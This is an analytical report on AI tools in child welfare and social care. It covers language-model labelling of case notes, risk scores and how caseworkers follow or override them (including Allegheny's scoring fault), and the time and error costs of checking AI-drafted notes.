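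The table assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch four out of five serious errors in the test with planted errors, the limit after 300 clean notes rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent, or roughly 620 notes a year.

A random sample also contains few unusual visits. If 30 of the 300 notes come from visits with an interpreter, and none of the 30 contains an error, the error rate for such visits could still be almost 10 per cent. The agency should audit more notes from visits where it expects errors, such as those with an interpreter, several children or two parents who contradict each other. It should report these results separately.

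Perron and colleagues found that a model can be accurate on average but often wrong about rare categories. At least 92 per cent of the model's labels were correct for each of five common types of drug, compared with 56 per cent for hallucinogens and 35 per cent for inhalants. In one summary, the model mistook the acid used to prepare crack cocaine for LSD. Hallucinogens and inhalants were both rare, so a few misreadings made up a large share of their labels. The same happens with a risk score when the outcome it predicts is rare.

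### Tracking families' progress in Toronto

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), researchers and staff from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto tested a model on a harder task. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. It writes a service plan for most families, with activities such as "develop a safety plan", and caseworkers record every contact in case notes. The team wanted to know whether software could use the notes to assess if a family was making progress on its plan.

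The data included 52,748 case notes and 1,213 service plans for 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. The team first used BERTopic, a program that groups similar texts, to find themes in the plans and notes. It then ran Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on local computers. The team prompted the model to summarize each note and answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated progress on a given activity.

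To check the answers, the first author read all 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases and consulted two colleagues from the agency on the unclear ones. The cases fell into four equal groups by length.

| Length of case | Agreement with human label | Kappa | Share of unrelated notes labelled as progress | Share of relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
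| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did best on short cases, where workers kept fairly close to the plan. In longer cases, it reported progress where there was none. If an activity was to build the family's "support system", the model tended to count any note that mentioned support as progress. The team had removed names to protect families, so the model also credited the wrong person when an activity was meant for one parent. It missed relevant notes when they used hospital acronyms or local terms that it did not link to mental health care.

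Better prompts or a newer model might fix much of this. Other cases were unclear even to the staff. In one, the plan said that the agency would find the parents a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. A caseworker might count that as progress on the plan, while managers might not. In the longest cases, the plans went out of date. A parent placed under house arrest, for instance, could no longer visit the child as planned.

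The team saw more promise in sorting notes by theme. In the longest cases, notes about health, conflict and legal trouble increasingly concerned matters outside the plan. Agency staff thought software might one day detect this and prompt workers to revisit the plan. The evidence for this is thinner than for the yes/no labels, because a person rather than the model had decided which notes were relevant to the plan, and the team only spot-checked the themes the model assigned.

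The study is valuable because it used real notes and reported errors by case length. But it covers one agency and one small model, and only one person labelled most of the notes, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. It also tested labels rather than drafts. The model based each answer on its own summary of the note, and the team did not audit those summaries, so omissions in them could have caused some of the wrong labels.

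### Better results on narrower questions

Models do much better when the answer is usually plain in the text. Qi and colleagues built four 500-record tests from Michigan investigation summaries. A model with only 4 billion parameters that worked through intermediate steps before answering reached a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96 for substance problems, opioids and firearms, and 0.74 for domestic violence, which depends more on context. Half the records in each test were positive, so an agency where firearms appear in 3 per cent of files should expect a larger share of its flags to be false alarms.

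High agreement can also rest on a broad definition. Perron and colleagues prompted the model to mark a drug as "present" if the summary mentioned its use, a concern about it or treatment for it, even if the person was in recovery. A mother who has taken methadone for five years and a mother who used heroin this morning would both count as "opioid: present". That is fine for the statewide statistics the researchers had in mind, but in an individual file the same correct label could mislead the next worker who reads it. The researchers also did not measure how often the model missed a particular drug.

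The Zurich study used a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to judge whether parents had cooperated. It matched the reviewers' agreed answer in 89 per cent of judgements, against 80 per cent for the team's earlier method. For the 89 per cent figure, Stoll and colleagues combined reports that showed cooperation with reports that contained no evidence either way. When the two were kept separate, accuracy was 78 per cent. The distinction may not matter for research on uncooperative parents, but it matters to a father who attended every appointment if his file reads the same as that of a man nobody contacted.

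### From labels to a risk score

Such labels are easy to turn into numbers, whether or not they are correct. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) did this with 37,201 notes from the Toronto agency about 583 families. Llama 3.1 labelled each note by whether it showed progress towards the family's goals, and a family's "risk" was the share of its notes labelled as showing no progress. The average risk was 0.44 for families served by the inner Toronto teams and 0.39 for the others. The researchers used the scores to study rationing, and say that such a score could direct scarce staff time to families who need it.

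This score is a proxy outcome built from text. It can rise because a child is in danger, but also because the plan is out of date or the caseworker has spent a month leaving voicemails. The model's errors distort it further. Suppose half the notes on each of two families show progress, so both should score 0.50. With the error rates from the earlier study, a family in the shortest group of cases would score about 0.44 and one in the 233–387 day group about 0.34. The longer and probably more complicated case would look safer, and the gap between the two scores would be wider than the one between inner and outer Toronto.

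### ChatGPT against 581 social workers

A language model's forecast can be scored against later events. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 twelve anonymised referrals that an English council had received in 2020. They told it to act as an experienced child protection social worker and to answer each question with a number from 0 to 100. In an earlier study, 581 social workers had answered the same questions, making 21,193 judgements.

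Every referral came with questions about how the council would respond and what kind of plan the child would have within 12 weeks. Other questions were specific to the family. For an 11-year-old whose uncle was taking and selling drugs in the family home, these were whether the council would hold a strategy meeting, whether someone would refer the boy again and whether he would come into care.

The researchers used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If someone gives a meeting a 70 per cent chance and it takes place, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The best social worker scored 0.22.

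According to the paper's text, ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals. But the paper's table, which gives scores to two decimal places, shows ten wins, one tie and one loss. The loss was on a police referral about possible child sexual exploitation, where ChatGPT scored 0.66 and the social workers 0.48 (lower is better).

Twelve referrals from one council is a very small sample, and the researchers ran ChatGPT only once on each. They chose the referrals to cover a range of outcomes, so the mix was not what a duty team would see in a normal week. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to social workers because it uses the average of their individual scores, while child protection teams often discuss cases before deciding. A team's pooled forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, and it usually scores better.

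ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. Perron, Qi, Stoll and their colleagues tested later models, but they compared the answers with the contents of the records or with human readings of those records, not with what later happened to the children.

Many of the questions were also about what the council would do. A forecaster could score well on questions about strategy meetings, plans and entries to care by learning how the council usually acts, just as a model that predicts removals can.

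### Scoring a recommendation

A recommendation is harder to score than a forecast because following it can change the outcome. Suppose the software suggests another visit within 14 days, and the investigator goes and finds the children are fine. The visit may have been unnecessary, or the mother may have found a sitter because she expected it. Selective labels therefore affect tests of recommendations as well as tests of risk scores.

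A "high risk" label is easier to test once the agency has defined it. The agency can then run the software on old cases, giving it only what each file contained on the day of the decision, and compute an AUC. If a file includes a court report written three months later, the model can take the outcome from the report instead of predicting it.

The agency can have experienced staff rate advice such as "consider a written safety plan" without knowing whether it came from the software or a colleague. Their ratings will show whether the software's advice is what good practitioners there would give, but not whether children are safer when workers follow it.

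## How caseworkers follow and override risk scores

A risk score affects a family only through what staff do after seeing it. *Better Together?* attributed the better outcomes for children in its trial to screening decisions and found no sign that investigators behaved differently. The tool would have no effect if screeners ignored every score, but if they accepted every score, they would act on its mistakes too. Soon after the AFST went live, a software fault showed Allegheny County's staff wrong scores, which allowed the county to see how closely they followed the scores.

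### The fault in the Allegheny tool

The AFST queries the county's databases when a screener runs it, and some of those queries wrongly returned zero. If the teacher had phoned about the hungry six-year-old while those queries were failing, the tool might have counted no earlier referrals even though a neighbour had once reported the family, and the screener would probably have seen a score that was too low. Because of a separate limitation, the tool displayed 0 for newborns until the end of November 2016.

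No researcher could ethically give screeners false scores for real children, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. They calculated each referral's correct score and compared staff decisions with both that score and the one displayed. They excluded calls that the county must investigate by law and families with an open investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

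The screeners' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one, so they did not show strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of the referrals whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They also screened in about 30 per cent of referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were lowest. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened services for more than half of the cases in the 11 to 15 range whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest.

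In a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a differently selected sample and controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They found that, of 10,946 referrals after the launch, the fault made the displayed score too low for 5,836 and too high for 2,652, though many of the errors were small. The score was exactly right for only 2,458. The fault also affected the "mandatory screen-in" flag, which the first version attached to removal scores of 18 or more. Staff could overrule the flag only with a supervisor's approval.

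| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral qualified for the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Referral did not qualify | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the referrals that should have carried a flag did not. Staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. That is reassuring for the children concerned, but it makes it hard to credit the flag with the rise in the screen-in rate for such referrals, from 65 to 77 per cent, after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores, and suggest that staff may have begun to pay more attention to family history.

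The county also changed screeners' work when it launched the tool in August 2016. Until then, screeners gathered information and supervisors decided. Screeners then began rating each referral for risk and safety and recommending a decision, which a supervisor approved or changed, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no policy change around the launch that could explain the rise, but the new division of labour looks like one, so the score may explain only part of it.

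### What screeners knew besides the score

Screeners had heard the caller describe what happened. They could also open the county's records, which still held the correct values when the tool mistakenly read zeros. Many had made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to interpret a family's history.

Before the launch, some screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they searched the county's data warehouse for nearly every report, while others said they did so less than half the time. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but could take an hour or more if the family had a long history. The fault study does not show whether the screeners who searched most also made up for the wrong scores, which would be the most useful thing for a manager to know.

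There is also no evidence that screeners noticed the fault. They may have recognised serious cases. In the follow-up, a referral with an understated score had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in as a referral that had the same correct score and displayed it accurately. Screeners who ignored the display would have treated the two alike, so the understated referrals were probably more worrying in ways that the scores did not measure. Investigators' decisions fit that explanation, since the understated referrals had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The researchers could also partly predict the errors from the facts of the case, so the errors were not random.

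The recalculated scores have a weakness too. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county named a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation can lead to such a change, which would make the recalculated score fit the screener's decision better than it should. The researchers think this source of error was minor.

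The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff screened in 57 per cent of wrongly flagged referrals, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged ones, and take this as a sign that people caught the mistakes. But the follow-up found only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, so the rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparing them with similar unflagged referrals is also more informative. In that comparison, a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and investigators were less likely to find a reason to stay involved. The result (p = 0.02) missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set, though it would pass the usual one of 0.05. They describe it as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

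The fault study is good evidence that experienced screeners in one county, who had access to the records, did not blindly accept scores that were too low, but it does not show that people in general catch a machine's errors. Screeners hired since 2016 have never done the job without a score, and nobody has tested whether they would do as well as the experienced screeners.

### Override rates and the cost of disagreeing

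Supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in the early period, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply about a third, probably partly because they excluded calls that nobody was allowed to screen out. Staff followed version 2's default 61 per cent of the time. Together, these figures show that staff often disagreed with the tool.

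An override rate does not measure how often the tool or the staff are wrong. A screener can believe that a score of 19 is accurate and still be right to screen the referral out, because the caller described nothing the agency could act on. The score is a prediction about the next two years, while the screener has to decide whether today's allegation needs a visit. An early study of the tool by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the county summarises, found that decisions matched the screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they matched the score.

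How often staff override a score also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. A screener who agreed with a mandatory flag only had to recommend an investigation. If she disagreed, she had to persuade a supervisor to go through an override process. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched two supervisors make 14 screening decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. At that pace, an override that took five extra minutes would nearly double the time a case needs. A supervisor with a queue of referrals might save that time by letting an investigation go ahead, even if nobody in the office thought the family needed a visit.

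Under the current protocols, the same pressure can work against a child. When the software sets the default to screen out, a person who is worried about the child has to make the extra effort to override it. Staff who see only the label "low-risk protocol" also can't tell whether an older child's referral scored 1 or 12, even though a 12 would give them more reason to look again.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where screening teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The county set no default decision based on the score. Access to the score slightly reduced screen-ins of low-risk referrals but had no consistent effect on higher-risk ones. The effect shrank over time, even though teams consulted the score more. Haim and Vaithianathan,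 who helped build the model, suggest that agencies could make it harder to disagree with the score by presuming an investigation for every high or very high score unless the team overrides that presumption and gives reasons.

The study is weak support for that proposal. The county's timestamps did not reliably separate morning from afternoon sessions before the tool launched, so the researchers could not check whether the two sessions made similar decisions without it. Morning teams screened in 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, but the score may have had little to do with that gap. A small effect also does not prove that staff should have followed the score more often, because the model uses no information from the current allegation.

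Asking for reasons is still a good idea because it leaves a record to examine later. But the cases of wrongly flagged families in Allegheny suggest that when one choice takes more work, staff lean toward the other. An agency could ask for a sentence of explanation whichever way staff decide, so that agreeing with the score takes as much work as disagreeing.

Labels can put pressure on caseworkers even where there is no default. The western county had not told teams what to do for any colour, but referrals just above the line between "high" and "very high", where the display turned from orange to red, were more likely to be investigated than those just below it. Most of the other boundaries made no difference.

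### Guessing what drives the score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours over two weeks in Allegheny's screening office, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Although the tool had been in use for about five years, staff were still rerunning it with altered data to work out what drove the score. One asked a researcher to explain it. Some of the staff's theories were wrong.

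The screeners decided whether to trust a score by piecing together, from the details of the allegation, what was happening in the family and why. In the teacher's case, a screener might reason that the children are alone because their mother works nights, and that they would be much safer if she found a sitter. The model has no access to that reasoning. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a related study, quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and the family's present situation. A statistical model might find that the old prison term predicts removal, but the worker has a point if nothing in the present allegation relates to it.

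Some screeners felt pressure to go along with the tool, or did not want to do the extra work of disagreeing. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback about it. The interviews cannot show how many decisions this changed, and only 7 of the 32 calls observed led to a recommendation with the tool. But the interviews do make the fault study's results harder to interpret, because screeners may agree with a score out of conviction or fatigue, and the county's data doesn't distinguish the two.

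All 18 of the county's screeners who answered Hornby Zeller Associates' 2017 follow-up survey said they were adequately prepared to use the tool, and most said they understood how the score worked. But 72 per cent thought scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, another 11 per cent thought this happened a moderate amount of the time, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The evaluators recommended increasing "user buy-in".

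That survey took place during the period the fault study covered, when fewer than a quarter of displayed scores were exactly right. The screeners mostly explained their doubts by saying that the tool could not account for a family's circumstances, so they had probably not detected the fault itself. Even so, their doubts deserved a technical check as well as more persuasion. An agency that logs every score a screener says looks wrong, and recalculates a sample of those scores each week, would have a good chance of finding a fault like Allegheny's early.

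### Discussions of the score in Colorado

Transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, are the most direct evidence of how people talk about a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings that covered 207 referrals. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score. Those teams first reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view, and only then looked at the score. Each referral took about 12 minutes on average.

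The teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score later entered care, from under 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20. But the caseworkers discussed only the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. An agency should still publish the observed rate beside a score, but that is evidently not enough to make people use it.

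The teams accepted scores that matched their view, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. When a score did not match, they explained it away. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a referral would score 8, but it scored 15. She asked whether the family had much history, heard that it did not, and kept her estimate of 8.

Some of the explanations were sound. For example, a low score meant little for a child with a fresh injury, because the model used no information from the current report. Other explanations were mistaken, such as the belief that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, when the model did not use criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials.

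Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both changes led to closer attention. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, which involved a new allegation of sexual abuse, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. In both cases the score prompted people to reconsider a doubt already in the file, which is probably the best use of a score.

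The recordings come from one county soon after the tool arrived, and people may behave differently on camera. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a related experiment by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found that Colorado staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. This is a sensible way to use a rough estimate, but it means the score has the most influence when staff know least about the family and are therefore least able to tell when it is wrong.

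### The death of a girl in Mie

A risk score that matches staff's own judgement can do harm if it leads them to close a question they should have kept open. This may have happened before the death of the four-year-old girl in Japan's Mie Prefecture whom a risk tool had scored at 39 per cent. An ambulance took her to hospital late on 25 May 2023, and she died the next morning after emergency surgery, according to Mie Prefecture's *Report of the Review Committee on Child Abuse Deaths* (2024). The hospital had reported suspected abuse, and police arrested her mother in June.

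Kishimoto and Kudo showed that the prefecture decided against temporary custody before the AI assessment, so the score cannot have been the reason. The Japan Times (2023), however, reported that the prefecture had based its decision on the assessment, which drew on about 13,000 past cases. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence is a tool to help doctors, not replace them* gave a second reason, that the mother had seemed willing to accept guidance from the child consultation centre.

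The score could still have reassured them afterwards, though it is unclear whether it did. Teams in Douglas County usually ended the discussion when the score supported their view, and staff in Mie may have thought 39 per cent low enough to do the same. The figure meant that 39 per cent of similar past cases had ended in custody, which was a reason to ask how this girl differed from the children in those cases. Looking at the score after deciding keeps it from swaying staff too early, but somebody then has to be willing to reopen the decision.

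### When overrides help

Allegheny's screeners made up for wrong scores because they had the caller's account and the original records, neither of which passed through the tool. A supervisor who sees only the score and a short summary of the same data is much less likely to catch an error. An agency should therefore keep the records as easy to open as the score, and check its system logs a year after launch to see whether staff still open them.

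Before the AFST, a screener typically needed 25 to 35 minutes to gather the information on a referral and write it up. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services presents a 5 per cent cut in processing time in Colorado as a gain in efficiency. It may be one, but if screeners saved that time by spending less of it reading the file, the agency has weakened its own check on the tool.

Staff also need to see the score and know roughly what went into it. Someone who can't tell whether a score is 1 or 12 can't judge how surprising it is. With a list of the facts used, Allegheny's screeners would have seen that the tool had counted no earlier referrals for a family with several, and Douglas County's teams would have known that their tool didn't use criminal records. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that such a list could also tempt people to skip the original records. Showing it only after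 staff have read the file and noted their own view would reduce that risk.

Finally, staff need to be free to disagree with the score in practice. Allegheny's rules always allowed overrides, yet some screeners felt pressured to agree. In the fault study, the only hint of automation bias appeared where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. Managers can help by treating a well-argued override as good work even when the child later enters care, because a sensible decision to screen out a referral that scored 19 will sometimes be followed by a removal.

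These conditions were observed where overrides went well, but nobody has varied them one at a time. An agency can run a modest version of that test without putting any child at risk. It could take 60 closed referrals, raise the score on 20, lower it on another 20, and ask staff to decide all 60 as if they were new. Half the staff could have the full records and half only a summary, with recent recruits in both groups. If the recruits follow the false scores more than their experienced colleagues, the agency should have them practise screening without a score before they use the tool on live calls.

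## How caseworkers check and correct drafted text

The investigator who visits the two children can check a draft against her memory of the visit, much as Allegheny's screeners could weigh a score against what the caller had told them. But reading the draft can also change what she remembers and thinks, so correcting it differs from overriding a score.

A screener has her own account of the referral before she sees a risk score, but an investigator forms much of her account by writing it. To describe a visit, she may have to decide, for example, whether a child's nights alone matter more than an empty fridge, and whether she believes a sister will come to help. If software writes the note, she starts from a finished account and looks for mistakes in it. She will probably notice a false sentence, such as one about an injury nobody mentioned. But if the draft leaves out a neighbour, she has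 no sentence to correct, and will add the neighbour only if she remembers the omitted detail herself.

In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with practitioners, three workers said they could "copy and paste" the case reports a tool had written. Junior workers particularly valued its guidance on tasks they knew less well, which are also the tasks where they are least likely to notice omissions.

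Drafts can also restore facts that a worker would have lost, since an investigator typing up notes at nine in the evening may forget to mention a neighbour. For *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI scribe for two weeks of care work with older people at home. The workers reported that it captured information they had missed during interviews.

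### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The fullest account of how social workers check drafts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study. Its researchers held 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with people's legal rights to care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools in children's or adults' services. The others were managers who bought or evaluated the tools, and experts from industry and universities.

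Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some could keep roughly to a nine-to-five day for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to ask children on WhatsApp about their day at school, beyond the contact the law required. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. Estimates of the time saved ranged from half of all documentation time to "two or three minutes here or there".

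Some caseworkers took only the transcript from the software and wrote their own reports, while others never recorded a visit and dictated notes to the tool afterwards. BASW reports that some worried the tools took away their professional judgement and their voice.

Even the most enthusiastic users had found errors. One draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed them before the record reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names. Some focused on the weather or the family's pets when what mattered was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called her tool's language about children horrific and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

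Every council expected staff to check the drafts, but with little agreement on what checking meant. Some social workers read quickly for obvious errors and pasted the text into the case system after two minutes. Others checked every line and saved no time. Imogen Parker, the Institute's associate director, writes in Global Government Forum that some spent hours checking.

No interviewee thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been more careful than their colleagues, but it is at least as likely that they had missed their own errors and so could not report them.

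An interview study therefore cannot show how many notes contain errors, what share of those errors staff catch, or how much more a line-by-line check finds than a two-minute one. The councils' own evaluations focus on efficiency and mostly do not provide this information either. Because the sample was mostly users, it may also have missed people who had tried a tool and given it up.

The interviews also don't compare the drafts with notes that people write unaided. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly may produce records as good as those an overstretched social worker writes, or better. An agency can test this by auditing some hand-typed notes the same way it audits the drafts, if it has recordings of the visits they describe.

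The Institute wants central government to extend its pilots, measure more than efficiency, and set up a centre to compare evidence on public-sector AI. It also wants records to show when AI helped to write them, and guidance on using the tools in statutory work. Some of the councils it spoke to banned this use, while others encouraged it.

### How much time is left after checking

When the Department of Health and Social Care announced its guidance on AI in November 2026, its main evidence on time savings was a two-year-old pilot in adult social care. Between April and July 2024, 19 social workers and a leadership support officer in Swindon used Magic Notes in 184 meetings, or about nine each. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), the time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half, which matches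 the headline figure of a 63 per cent cut in "admin time".

The council seems to have measured this itself. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from a network of public-sector technology managers, says the council produced the evaluation, with baseline time studies and staff surveys. The supplier's version, Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, calls the evaluation independent. It also says write-ups used to take "up to" four hours. If four hours was the maximum rather than the typical time, the comparison exaggerates the saving.

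None of these accounts explains how staff timed their work or whether the hour and a half included checking the draft. It probably included some editing, since staff had to finish the assessment. The table shows the time saved if a proper check is added to the hour and a half, first with the published starting point and then with an invented one of three hours.

| Extra time for checking | Total write-up time | Saving if it used to take 4 hours | Saving if it used to take 3 hours |
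|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes (63 per cent) | 1 hour 30 minutes (50 per cent) |
| 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes (56 per cent) | 1 hour 15 minutes (42 per cent) |
| 60 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes (38 per cent) | 30 minutes (17 per cent) |

Playing back a 35-minute conversation and correcting the draft takes about an hour. On the published figures, Swindon would still save a good deal of time after this check. If the work actually took three hours without the tool, most of the saving would disappear.

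The average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes before the pilot to 35 minutes during it. The council counts this as a benefit, and some of the difference may have been pauses for note-taking. But if people also said less, the recording contains fewer facts, and caseworkers could not find what is missing by checking the draft against it.

Beam also commissioned an evaluation of 91 staff in Swindon and two other councils by Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that some of the 11 interviewees found corrections slow because the tool took a long time to process changes. Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* says the tool halves paperwork, and that Procter analysed metadata from over 900 recordings and interviewed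 social workers. Metadata can show how often and for how long staff used the tool, but not how long they would have taken to write the notes by hand.

When a document is short, checking it can more easily cancel out the time saved by drafting it with the tool. In another Magic Notes pilot, Coram (2025) reports that the time needed to write up supervision meetings fell from 40 minutes to under 10. An extra 15-minute check would remove about half of that saving, and a 60-minute check would make the tool slower than typing. Coram also reports that the pilot's transcripts were over 96 per cent accurate. If that figure refers to words, the transcript of an hour's visit could still contain about 300 wrong words.

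Estimates for whole services often rest on an assumed saving per meeting. The probation service in England and Wales used a tool called Justice Transcribe to summarise over 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026. The Ministry of Justice (2026) gives a saving of around ten minutes per meeting as a "broad operational assumption", or about 200,000 hours in total. Ten more minutes of checking per meeting would cancel this saving. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports an estimate of 450,000 hours a year from a National Audit Office case study. In June the Ministry of Justice (2026) described its own yearly forecast as modelled, "not a measure of observed time saved".

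Before Dumfries and Galloway Council adopted Magic Notes, it studied how its children and families staff spent their week, and it plans to repeat the study after a year of full use. The result should cover the whole workforce, which matters because only about 300 of the 1,100 people the council trained use the tool regularly. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, said the council would not use the time saved to give social workers more cases, though he knew some other areas had done so.

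Parker argues that councils should reserve some of the time saved on assessments for review. This would protect accuracy as well as staff. If a manager adds cases because each assessment now takes two and a half hours less, social workers will have to find time for them somewhere, and checking is the easiest task to shorten.

### Errors that stay in the record

Suppose an agency produces 50,000 notes a year, 1,000 of the drafts contain one serious error each, and staff catch 70 per cent of those errors. That leaves 300 errors in the record. If they fell on notes at random, a family with 20 notes would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one error in its file.

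The overall catch rate can hide large differences between types of error. In this invented breakdown, staff find most false statements but fewer than half of the omissions.

| Type of error | In the drafts | Caught | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 600 | 540 (90 per cent) | 60 |
| Omission | 400 | 160 (40 per cent) | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 (70 per cent) | 300 |

Omissions make up 40 per cent of the errors in the drafts but 80 per cent of the errors that remain in the record. A supervisor who samples finished notes would find few false statements and could easily conclude that review was working.

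A second reader will catch less than 70 per cent of the errors left after the first check, because those errors are harder to see and a manager who was not at the visit can't check the record against their own memory. Morgan described an extra check by first-line managers in Dumfries and Galloway to ensure that records are personal to the child or family and do not look as though AI wrote them. Making records personal is a good aim, but hiding AI's role could remove clues that would prompt a later reader to be careful. It also conflicts with the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to make AI-written records identifiable.

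Public support for these tools also depends on a social worker checking the drafted text. In the survey experiment with English carers, some read about a social worker who took notes by hand and others about one who used an AI tool. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that attitudes were much worse when the scenario did not mention a social worker checking the AI summary. When it did, carers rated the process as more transparent than taking notes by hand, though they had more doubts about privacy and about whether the council treated the person as more than a case. A council that promises families a human check should therefore know how many errors its social workers catch.

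Evidence from medicine suggests that professional review does not stop every error. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports findings by Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. If clinicians read the scribes' notes before filing them, they missed mistakes that their training should have helped them to spot. Stanciuc also reports that the NHS uses 27 of these scribes and that none is regulated as a medical device. Six months earlier, Bruff had told the webinar that healthcare tools did come under those rules. A council should not assume that a regulator has tested a product just because hospitals use it.

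Neither the Healthwatch findings nor the "copy and paste" remarks measure automation bias. An experiment to measure it would need drafts with known errors and a comparison group that wrote its own notes. Parker says it is unclear how well the current review works, so for now an agency has to measure this with its own staff.

### Writing down a view before opening the draft

The software can hide the draft until the investigator has answered a few questions in her own words. She might dictate for two minutes in the car about what she saw, what worries her most and who helps the family. If she mentioned a neighbour who helps and the draft leaves him out, she can compare the two accounts and notice the gap. This helps her catch omissions that ordinary proofreading misses, and it makes her form her own view of the visit before she reads the software's version.

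One social worker in the Turing evaluation, who has ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis, already did something close to this. The worker talked to Magic Notes for about 20 minutes, explaining what the person being assessed had said and giving their own view, and the tool organized it. The draft still needed changes, but the assessment took at most half as long as before. With this kind of dictation, the worker still does the thinking. But if nobody records the visit, an auditor can check the draft only against the worker's memory.

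Investigators who write their own account of a case before seeing the draft may not reconsider that account afterward. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, reached a view before they saw the risk score and then explained away scores that did not fit. An agency could ask supervisors to read a sample of cases in which the investigator's first account differs from the approved note. Supervisors would also see whether investigators have started to type "see draft" instead of writing their own account.

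### Linking each sentence to the recording

When each sentence links to the matching moment in the audio, an investigator can check a doubtful claim in seconds, which makes a thorough check practical. In adult social care at Newcastle City Council, staff must review the transcript and correct any errors or omissions before they paste a note into the case system. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation a year. Playing it all back would take three or four people a full year, and reading the transcripts at 240 words a minute would take about 3,300 hours.

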